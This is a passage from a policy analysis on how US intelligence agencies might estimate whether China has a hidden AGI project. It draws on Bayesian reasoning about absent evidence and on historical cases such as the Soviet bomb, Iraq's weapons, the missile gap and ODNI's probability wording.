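| Research centred on robots | Large robot training sites and rapid gains in unfamiliar physical tasks | Analysts are watching only language model rankings |

An agency could assign a different analyst to each form a breakthrough might take and ask each one what evidence would show that form was absent. The search for a secret state project would be the easiest to explain to a president, but in 2024 it would probably have missed DeepSeek, a hedge fund subsidiary that was publishing its models.

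## Missing evidence, concealment and deception

If an agency searches for a secret Chinese AGI project for a year and finds nothing, there may be no project, the agency may have overlooked one, or China may have deliberately hidden one. A search for a state project in 2024, for example, would have overlooked DeepSeek. These situations look much the same from Washington but call for different responses. An agency that overlooked a project should look elsewhere. If China is hiding one, the agency should also ask whether someone planted any evidence it does find.

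### When silence counts

If a search could have found signs of a project but did not, that is some evidence that the project does not exist. The evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to detect a real project.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Analysts give a 10% chance that a project exists. Their search would detect a real project 60% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a project becomes:

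**(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895, or about 4.5%**

If the search would detect a real project only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists only to about 8.6%. Analysts therefore can't interpret a lack of findings until they have estimated how likely the search was to detect a project.

An alarm from the better search would have raised the probability of a project from 10% to 57%, while silence lowers it to 4.5%. The search has a 10.5% chance of producing an alarm and an 89.5% chance of silence, and the average of 57% and 4.5%, weighted by those chances, is the original 10%. So if an alarm would raise the probability, silence must lower it.

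The next table applies the better search to 10,000 imaginary cases and separates deliberately hidden projects from the rest. It assumes that the search misses three quarters of the deliberately hidden projects and a quarter of the others, which gives the same 60% overall.

| Situation | Cases before the search | Chance of silence | Cases left after silence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 9,000 | 95% | 8,550 | 95.5% |
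| Project nobody has hidden | 700 | 25% | 175 | 2.0% |
| Project hidden on purpose | 300 | 75% | 225 | 2.5% |

If a project exists, the probability that it is hidden was 30% before the search and is 56% now that the search has found nothing. An analyst can therefore correctly say that if a project escaped this search, somebody probably hid it. But the probability that a hidden project exists at all fell from 3% to 2.5%.

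Searching again helps only if the second search could catch what the first one missed. A second, independent search of the same quality would lower the overall probability from 4.5% to about 2%. Another satellite pass over the same roofs would barely lower it, because both passes would miss a project in a basement.

Missing information can point towards concealment when it would normally be available. Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, a subject they had regularly published on before. Failing to find a secret AGI project in Inner Mongolia is not suspicious in the same way, because nobody expects to find one there.

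### The Soviet bomb

After 1945, Stalin's security ministry cut off nearly all news of Soviet nuclear research, and American analysts had to estimate its progress from scraps of information. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their estimates became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

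The forecast depended heavily on the lack of evidence that the Soviet Union had enough uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich Soviet deposits, and the United States and Britain had bought most of the good ore elsewhere, so analysts concluded that the Soviet programme must be small. But the surveys were a poor guide to what Soviet miners could find and use after the war, and by 1946 those miners were exploiting low-grade deposits in the Ural Mountains.

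The analysts also had evidence that the programme was large. In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium. According to further reports, it made 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this was far more than the estimated Soviet ore reserves could support, but they trusted the reserve estimate.

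Soviet heavy water production was another misleading sign. Reactors that make plutonium from ordinary uranium need either heavy water or pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA tracked heavy water production without knowing that the Soviets had chosen graphite for the reactor that made their plutonium.

Some Americans were far more confident than the CIA. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that Groves had asked the American companies that built his plants how long the Soviets would take to copy them. A vice president of Union Carbide thought that one kind of plant would take them at least ten years. The companies knew their own plants well, but they assumed that the Soviets would build a bomb the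 American way and without help from spies.

Historians disagree about why the estimates failed. Timothy McDonnell, writing in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), emphasises access. Americans became sure that Germany had no bomb only after they reached its laboratories and scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Access surely mattered, since Soviet secrecy hid a great deal, but the calcium reports are a strong objection to treating it as the full explanation, because analysts had them and did not use them. Steury blames the analysts' failure to combine what they had, and does not think that a Soviet deception campaign misled them about the uranium.

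A separate organisation detected the test. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions (Burr 2009). The system was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. According to an official account released by the National Security Archive, this was about two years before anyone expected it to have anything to detect.

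On 3 September 1949, paper filters on an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of radioactive dust. This was the monitoring system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so an alert alone was weak evidence of a nuclear test. On 9 September, the CIA's director told President Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" but could not yet say what had caused it, according to Foreign Policy magazine.

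Further flights collected more dust, the navy tested rainwater, and the British sent up their own aircraft. Laboratories identified the radioactive elements in the samples. Fission produces a distinctive mixture of them, and since each decays at a known rate, scientists could estimate when the explosion had happened. They concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded in late August. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

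Before the flights became routine, a lack of detections would have meant nothing. Afterwards it was fair evidence that nobody had tested a bomb, but it was little evidence about whether Soviet factories were making one. The detection system's secrecy also helped, because Soviet leaders did not know it existed and so had no reason to disguise or fake the debris.

### Iraq before and after 1991

American intelligence made two opposite mistakes about missing evidence in Iraq. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report to President Bush, describes both.

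In November 1990, analysts had detected no formal, coordinated Iraqi programme to build nuclear weapons, so they inferred that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a large programme and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. They had treated the lack of evidence as though their search would have found such a programme.

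The second mistake was a reaction to the first. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal joint judgement, stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found none of this. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told Bush the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

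The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and failed to account for old stockpiles. But the suspicion hardened until analysts in effect required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy stockpiles, so very few people could have been such a source.

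The clearest example is the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and some analysts called this a "cover story". Iraq would have given the same explanation whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate. The tubes themselves were better evidence, because they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had shown to inspectors in 1996. That match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets. The commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

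Analysts also blamed Iraqi deception when satellite pictures from 2001 contradicted Curveball, an Iraqi defector who claimed to know about the mobile factories. If pictures confirming his story would have made the factories' existence more likely, pictures contradicting it had to make it less likely. Analysts could reasonably have argued that Iraq was good at hiding things and lowered their estimate only a little, but they had no good reason to ignore the pictures or count them as further proof of Iraqi cunning.

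Analysts also mistook the effect of more satellite coverage for an increase in Iraqi activity. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. The same thing could happen with China. If Washington doubled its coverage of Inner Mongolia after a frightening report, it would see more lorries and construction there even if nothing had changed.

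Iraq's behaviour made the error easier to make. Saddam wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, so he destroyed his stockpiles after the Gulf War. He also wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so he kept obstructing inspectors. He was therefore likely to obstruct them whether or not he still had weapons. The WMD Commission doubted that considering this would have changed the agencies' conclusion, but found that they never seriously asked whether Iraq might be telling the truth.

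The lack of internal objections was weak evidence too. The commission found no sign that political pressure had altered the analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) replied that the commission's report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. An official who hears no dissent should check whether people who objected earlier were punished.

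### What would correspond to fallout

The calcium from Bitterfeld pointed to a Soviet bomb project, and the radioactive dust later showed that it had succeeded. An AGI project would also leave plenty of evidence of effort, but it is disputed whether success would leave evidence of its own.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that the first deployment of a superintelligence is unlikely to produce evidence like the fallout that filters caught after the 1949 Soviet nuclear test, and that governments may accept its arrival only gradually. Even with the fallout evidence, some senior American officials doubted the Soviet test until they saw supporting intelligence.

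*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also finds that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. The same problem affects proposals to deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it, because a government must first know the project has gone too far. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the possible red lines for such a policy unclear and impossible to monitor.

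Others are more hopeful about detection, at least for large projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, though not impossible. It estimates that, of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace many of the rest. About a million would remain unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster. That limit offers little reassurance, because a million chips could fill ten sites of the size the paper calls difficult to hide.

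How chips are hidden matters as much as how many there are. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a developer could technically hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that mines would be easier and ordinary industrial buildings easier still. Lorries and staff can come and go at a warehouse without attracting attention. A laboratory could also run the secret work inside a known data centre, so that it would not need to hide a building at all.

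A secret project may be most likely to leak through its people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance each year of revealing it to someone who passes it to American intelligence. If 500 people know that the project exists, the chance of at least one leak in a year is over 99%. If only 20 people have seen the test results that show whether the system is AGI, the chance that at least one of them leaks the results is about 18%. Real leaks are not independent, because good security or a frightened workforce affects everyone at once. Still, spies might reveal a large project long before they could confirm its success.

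The table compares the traces that the two kinds of project leave.

| | Soviet bomb | Chinese AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips |
| Other uses for the input | Few in such quantities | Many, including ordinary AI services |
| Sites | Reactors and processing plants | Data centres, which may also serve customers |
| People | Physicists and engineers, including German specialists | Researchers, mostly in competing companies |
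| Trace of success | Radioactive debris from a test | Test records inside the laboratory |
| When outsiders could see success | Within days | When the owner uses or reveals the system, or someone leaks |

As the second row shows, even a good estimate of Chinese chips would be weaker evidence than the Bitterfeld calcium. A buyer of 100,000 chips may be running a chatbot, while anyone who bought calcium of that purity by the wagonload was almost certainly making uranium metal.

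The history of nuclear inspections also shows that effort does not guarantee success. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the modern network of about 300 stations that listen for nuclear tests and sample the air. But an older inspection system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's. In each known case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. A search for secret AI work is more like the search for undeclared sites than the search for explosions, and there may be no equivalent of a nuclear test to reveal what the search missed.

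Power use, chips and staff would therefore probably reveal a large new project, so failing to find one should noticeably lower its probability, perhaps by as much as the 60% search did. They would be much less likely to reveal that a known laboratory had succeeded. Finding no evidence of success is closer to the 20% search, which lowered the probability only from 10% to 8.6%.

The nearest equivalent to nuclear fallout would be the effects of using an AGI, such as attacks on foreign networks or a run of scientific results, because these would reach people outside the laboratory. But the owner decides when to use it and can wait. Washington could still prepare before anyone expects a result, as the air force did in 1947. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring.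 An agency that set these up only after an alarming report would not know what normal leaks or hiring looked like.

### Reasons to hide strength and reasons to feign it

Governments sometimes hide a capability and later exaggerate it. Moscow kept its bomb secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme. After Truman revealed the test, Burr writes, Soviet officials tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. Moscow hid its strength and then inflated it within a month, so an observer who assumed that it always did one or the other would have been wrong.

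Beijing would have similar reasons to hide AGI. News of it could lead Washington to tighten chip controls, increase funding for American laboratories or attack the project. Beijing would have grounds to fear an attack, since American researchers have openly discussed the idea. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines a proposal under which states would be expected to disable threatening AI projects through cyberattacks or even missile strikes. It argues that the proposal's supporters underestimate how hard it is to see what a rival has built.

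Beijing could also gain from pretending to have AGI. If American leaders believed that Chinese AI could find every weakness in their networks, they might be more cautious in a crisis over Taiwan. But the same belief could provoke the attack that the bluff was meant to prevent, much as Saddam Hussein's attempt to look strong ended in the invasion of Iraq.

Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress. A start-up that seems close to AGI can more easily attract investors, engineers and subsidies. One with a real advantage may keep quiet to protect its method, to hide that it distilled an American model, or to stop the state from taking control of its work. Because of export controls, a laboratory might also understate its progress to stay off an American blacklist, or overstate what it achieves with Chinese chips to persuade Washington that the controls are useless.

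A false claim of AGI may be intended for Chinese officials rather than Americans. To get a larger grant, a laboratory director in Hangzhou might tell a ministry that his system has reached AGI. American analysts who intercept the message may trust it more than a press release because it was secret, but the director would still have had a reason to lie to the ministry.

A laboratory loses little by falsely claiming a breakthrough until someone asks for a demonstration. Hiding a strong system means giving up the customers and prestige it could bring, and stopping staff from using it in ways that outsiders would notice. A private company should find this concealment harder to sustain than a ministry would.

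A developer can make a model look weaker in tests than it is, but can't easily make a weak model solve new problems that outsiders have kept secret. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that secure hardware could help confirm that testers received the same model the developer actually uses. However, China would have to agree to this, the hardware might not withstand tampering by a state, and the check would not show whether a better model existed elsewhere.

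### Making a claim of concealment testable

"China has AGI and is hiding it" cannot be tested, because it fits any result. A leak would support it, and a lack of leaks could be explained by good secrecy. Analysts can make the claim testable by specifying what China is supposedly hiding, where and how. Each method of concealment needs supplies and people, so it leaves its own traces.

Even an underwater data centre could leave evidence, because few factories make the pressure vessels it would need and few ships can lay the power cables. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* recommends watching both. If the factories had no unusual orders and the ships made no unexplained voyages, an underwater project would be much less likely. For a site disguised as a warehouse, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the records of companies that sell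 specialised data-centre parts, but concedes that a well-guarded site could still escape notice.

Analysts also need to estimate the chance of detection before they look. They could measure it by asking an imagery team to find data centres whose locations the agency already knows from other sources. If the team finds 12 of 20, the agency has some basis for estimating a 60% detection rate, at least for sites that nobody tried to hide. Sites that China had once concealed and later revealed would be a better test, if the agency knew of enough of them.

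Suppose analysts give a 3% chance to one specific kind of hidden project and choose three independent checks. Each would find a real project of that kind half the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If all three find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.4%. The project may have bought its parts from suppliers that nobody was watching, but that is a narrower claim than the original one, so it has to start with a lower probability. Otherwise, an analyst can rescue the hypothesis after every failed search by adding another layer of secrecy.

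A claim that China is feigning AGI should also be testable. A laboratory that is bluffing would be expected to avoid tests that outsiders control, or to insist on choosing the problems itself. A refusal would be weak evidence of a bluff, because a laboratory with a real secret might refuse too. But if analysts would still call an ability a bluff after the system had demonstrated it in a test that outsiders controlled, their theory cannot be disproved.

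The WMD Commission recommended that some groups of analysts be assigned to argue against the prevailing view, and wrote that such groups "must be licensed to be troublesome". It added that they should not always argue for a greater threat, and considered that habit a flaw of the Team B exercise of the 1970s, when outside experts reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. For China, one group could assume that a laboratory is hiding AGI and list what it would have to conceal. Another could assume that the laboratory is telling the truth when it denies having AGI, and check whether an ordinary, secretive company would produce the same evidence.

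## Past errors and how to state confidence

Researchers who have counted intelligence agencies' errors about nuclear weapons seem to disagree about which direction the agencies usually err in, partly because they counted different things. If the agencies usually erred in one direction about rivals' technology, a president could correct for it.

### Counting errors about nuclear weapons

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Writing for Good Authority in 2018, he reported that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. He also found that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, though he considered the 2002 Iraq estimate a major exception.

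Koch's *Weapons grade* describes the work of Alexander Montgomery-Amo, a political scientist who sees the opposite pattern, a decades-old habit of overestimating nuclear threats. Miller (2021) checked 199 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% were correct, but the errors changed direction over time. The counts below are calculated from percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

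| Period | Wrong when predicting that a country would seek weapons | Wrong when predicting that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 32 | 4 of 11 |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 51 | 13 of 105 |

In the late 1950s, American analysts wrongly credited seven countries, including Canada, Japan and West Germany, with nuclear ambitions at least twice each. From 1960, they underestimated such ambitions more often than they overestimated them. Bollfrass's ratio begins in the 1960s, so it leaves out the years when analysts overestimated most.

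Miller also counted judgements about what governments wanted, while Bollfrass focused mainly on how far their programmes had got. Both findings can be true of the same agency. Suppose analysts predict that ten countries will build a bomb, and only three do, each two years earlier than expected. The analysts have overestimated how many countries would build a bomb and underestimated how quickly those three would do it.

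A ratio of ten to one still looks high compared with Miller's 13 to 8, and some of the difference may come from scoring. In 1969, for example, British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. Bollfrass notes in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* that the prediction was literally correct, though it would have been little help to a minister who relied on it. Miller had to leave out 54 judgements because they used words such as "could" or "might". Smith recalls in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* trying to calculate how often the American estimates were right and finding it impossible.

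The Indian case also shows how quickly analysts can swing between overestimating and underestimating a program. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American and British analysts overstated how fast India could build weapons. By the early 1970s they were so focused on the Chinese threat that they missed India's preparations for its own test. After India's test they overestimated its eagerness for an arsenal, and Bollfrass thinks this was partly to make up for having missed the preparations. Analysts whom DeepSeek surprised in 2025 could overrate the next Chinese model for the same reason.

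Some of this record probably applies to AI. Bollfrass found that agencies were less accurate about large, complex programmes and those that relied on imports, and more accurate where international inspectors had access. China's AI effort is large, relies partly on imported chips and has no international inspectors. He also found that agencies were more likely to overestimate a country they believed to be in an arms race, and many American officials describe AI as an arms race.

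Past errors are a reason to expect mistakes about Chinese AI, but their direction is a weaker guide to whether new estimates will be too high or too low. Much of the nuclear record concerns whether a government wanted a bomb, whereas several Chinese laboratories openly say they want AGI and the doubt is whether they can build it. The record therefore doesn't justify raising or lowering every estimate by a fixed amount.

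### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had expected Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be about right. After the launches they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a large Soviet force. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes their reaction as somewhat panicked. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

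The table compares some of the forecasts with later counts of Soviet launchers. It also includes two forecasts from after the missile gap.

| Date and source of forecast | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, national estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| December 1960, Air Force | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961, national estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1964, national estimate | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
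| October 1965, national estimate | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

Analysts had little direct information about Soviet missile production, so they relied heavily on assumptions. One of their few clues was a long pause in missile tests in 1958 and 1959. Air Force analysts thought the missile was finished and the Soviet Union was already deploying it. CIA, Army and Navy analysts suspected technical trouble. The pause was consistent with both explanations, and satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. The analysts who suspected trouble were right, and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of the bulky first model and wait for a better one.

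The later forecasts were too low because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed agency, expected no more than 900 by mid-1970.

Analysts could also overestimate one capability while underestimating another. In 1960, they exaggerated the number of Soviet ICBMs but expected the Soviet Union to deploy only about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles. It eventually deployed 709. Garthoff attributes this to mirror-imaging. Americans worried most about missiles that could reach the United States, while Soviet leaders also worried about American bases and allies close to their borders. Similarly, analysts might overrate a Chinese rival to the best American chatbot while underrating Chinese progress in factory robots.

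### Worst-case analysis

Analysts during the missile gap tended to fill holes in their information with pessimistic assumptions. This is a form of worst-case analysis, in which analysts report the most dangerous plausible explanation instead of the most likely one. Garthoff explains that it seemed prudent because the United States might lose a war if they underestimated the Soviet threat, but would only buy more weapons than it needed if they overestimated it.

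One of the two errors can do much more harm than the other. A president should take a 10% chance of a dangerous Chinese system seriously, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The potential harm justifies acting on a low probability, but it doesn't justify reporting a higher one. Suppose an analyst believes the chance is 10% but reports 40% to be safe. If the president, not knowing this, adds a margin of safety too, the government has counted the same caution twice.

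Pessimistic assumptions also compound faster than they seem to. Suppose analysts estimate how many chips a Chinese laboratory has, how efficient its training methods are and how long it can keep a secret. For each, they choose a value with only a 10% chance of being too low. If the three are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three values are too low. A laboratory that matches all three almost certainly doesn't exist, even though each assumption looks careful on its own.

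Garthoff also criticises analysts for treating Soviet forces as fixed. They rarely considered that Moscow might be responding to American forces, which Washington had built partly because of the analysts' own estimates. An exaggerated report about Chinese AI could have a similar effect if it led American laboratories to cut safety testing and Chinese ones to follow. Overestimating the threat would then do far more harm than paying for unnecessary precautions.

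Policymakers still need to hear about the worst case. Analysts can describe both the most likely explanation and the most dangerous plausible one, and give a probability for each. The president can then decide which to prepare for, a choice Garthoff thinks belongs to policymakers.

### Sources with a stake in the answer

The Air Force benefited from high forecasts of Soviet missile strength because it operated American bombers and ICBMs, and Congress was more likely to pay for new ones if the Soviet force looked large. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to doubt the missile gap. Garthoff considers the CIA the agency least influenced by such interests, but the Army and Navy's low figures were the most accurate. In 1964 the Air Force again gave the highest forecast, and that time it was the closest. Always discounting the agency with the most to gain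 would therefore have worked in 1960 but not in 1964.

Several groups have a stake in how the US government judges Chinese AI. Each has information the government needs, and most could benefit from either an overestimate or an underestimate.

| Source | What it may know | Why it might exaggerate Chinese progress | Why it might play it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services | How China's forces use AI | To win money for American AI weapons | To protect older programmes that AI might replace |
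| American AI companies | Who tries to copy their models, and how rival models perform | To win subsidies or looser regulation by stressing a race | To assure investors that they are ahead |
| Supporters of export controls | Smuggling cases and chip counts | To argue for tighter controls | To show that the present controls work |
| Chip sellers | Orders, shipments and customers' plans | To argue that controls have failed | To argue that further sales are harmless |

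Knowing that a source has an interest is not enough to tell which way to correct its claims. If a chip seller would oppose export controls whether China was ahead or behind, its opinion of the controls is poor evidence of China's position, but its shipping records may still be excellent evidence of how many chips China has. If an export-control advocate reports that a Chinese laboratory trained a leading model on chips made entirely in China, the report deserves extra weight because it damages the advocate's own case.

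A supplier can know a great deal about a customer's program and still draw few conclusions, as West Germany did with Argentina. The West German government promoted nuclear exports, and a German firm had contributed the most to Argentina's nuclear technology. Bollfrass found that German intelligence understood Argentina's equipment well but avoided definite predictions. In 1974 it reported that Argentina had possibly produced plutonium outside international safeguards, but it did not report that Argentina had already separated small amounts. Bollfrass does not show that the wish to sell reactors caused this caution. Still, a government that relies on what Nvidia knows about its Chinese customers should ask for the records as well as the company's interpretation of them.

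Pressure can also come from other agencies. In April 1950, CIA analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not necessarily attack even once it had 200 atomic bombs. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau all disagreed. Garthoff calls the CIA's first judgement sensible, but says the agency gave way under pressure two months later and joined a more alarming consensus.

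Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), now forbids analysts to shape a judgement to suit a policy. It also provides for an ombudsman to hear complaints about political pressure. The ombudsman works in the Director of National Intelligence's office, and analysts elsewhere must normally complain to their own agency first. As long as the director also leads the Super Intelligence Force, Congress might reasonably want another way to hear from analysts who disagree with him.

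### Words for probability

Sherman Kent ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. His essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964) describes how he learned that readers could badly misunderstand a carefully agreed phrase. In 1951 the office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

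Kent proposed giving each common expression of likelihood a numerical range. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points, and "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6. Many colleagues resisted, but ODNI now requires analysts to choose terms from a similar scale.

| Directive 203 expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
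| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale prevents misunderstandings like the one over Yugoslavia, at least among readers who know the scale. It is less useful for tracking a growing threat. In the worked example, the cluster raised the probability of a breakthrough to 6%, and the laboratory's silence then raised it to 11%. Both figures fall within the range for "very unlikely", so a president who saw only the words would not notice that the risk had nearly doubled. Analysts can avoid this by giving the number beside the words.

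A clearly worded judgement can still be wrong. In 1962, US agencies unanimously judged that Soviet leaders would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, but American aircraft later photographed missile sites there. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) credits Kent with anticipating research on bias and probability, but argues that he was wrong to think analysts would soon forecast world events with scientific accuracy.

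### Confidence and dissent

Probability is how likely an event is, while analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also give a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory will release a new model this month, but with low confidence, because one phone call could change the figure to 5% or 95%.

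Since 2015, ODNI has barred analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. If a report says "we have high confidence that a breakthrough is unlikely", a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and "breakthrough". Senior officials had complained about such sentences before the rule was added.

The rule has not removed the confusion. Directive 203 never defined confidence levels, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. Agencies agreed on the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria for them. All of them considered the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to use "moderate". Some combinations of likelihood and confidence also make no sense, according to the paper, such as saying that a country will "almost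 certainly" invade tomorrow but that analysts have low confidence in that judgement.

In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried expressing probability as a percentage and confidence in the sources as a letter. It soon dropped the experiment, although the system would have separated probability from confidence more clearly than two sets of similar words do.

ODNI requires agencies to consider significant disagreements fully and tell the reader about them. In Cold War estimates, a dissenting agency usually added a footnote. The Air Force's footnotes on missile numbers were useful because they gave figures that others could later check. Its footnotes claiming that Moscow sought decisive military superiority were less useful because, as Garthoff found, they appeared in most estimates on the subject for 30 years, so readers could learn little from them about any one year's evidence. In a good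 dissent, the agency identifies which evidence it interprets differently.

### How overconfident officials are

A numerical scale helps only if people who say "90%" are right about 90% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested this with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending defence colleges in Canada, the United States and Europe. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as "NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined", for a total of 63,130 judgements.

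When officials who answered in numbers gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Those who claimed complete certainty were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officials who answered in words were also overconfident, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the correct answer (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time.

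Officials were also too ready to believe what a question suggested. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, some judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others judged the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. A president who asks only "Does China have AGI?" may therefore get a higher probability than one who asks analysts to divide 100% among all five explanations.

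A short warning about overconfidence improved officials' estimates. Before the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group read about earlier participants' overconfidence, which took two minutes on average. This group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), mainly because they gave less extreme answers. Their average was still worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may not last.

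Friedman measured quick personal judgements, not reports that teams had researched and reviewed. He cites an earlier study that found analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit *under*confident across 1,514 forecasts. His results are therefore a better guide to what an adviser says in a meeting than to a formal estimate.

His practical advice also needs adjusting for rare events. He suggests that officials treat something they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. This might work for his paired statements, half of which were true, but an official who applied it to a report of Chinese AGI would raise a well-founded 2% to something near 40%. An analyst who fears being overconfident about a rare event should instead move their estimate towards its base rate.

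### A specimen judgement

The following judgement concerns an invented laboratory. It applies the directive's rules to a case much like the worked example.

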